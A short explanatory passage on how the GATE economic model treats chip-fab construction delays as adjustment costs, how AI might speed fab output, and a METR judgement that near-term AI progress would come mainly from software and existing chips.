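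Even if AI discovered a better chipmaking process tomorrow, a factory to use it would cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build. *GATE* represents such delays as adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand computing capacity quickly. In the model, AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research, but adjustment costs slow this investment.

Part of the delay in opening new fabs comes from a lack of customers, as with Intel's and Samsung's American fabs, and strong demand for AI chips could shorten it. AI could also raise output at existing fabs, for instance by finding the causes of defects sooner, though a fab that already has a high yield has little left to gain.

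METR found no sign of major obstacles to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that judgement. Chip factories can hardly benefit from AI's help within a year, so any acceleration in that time would have to come mainly from software and better use of existing chips.
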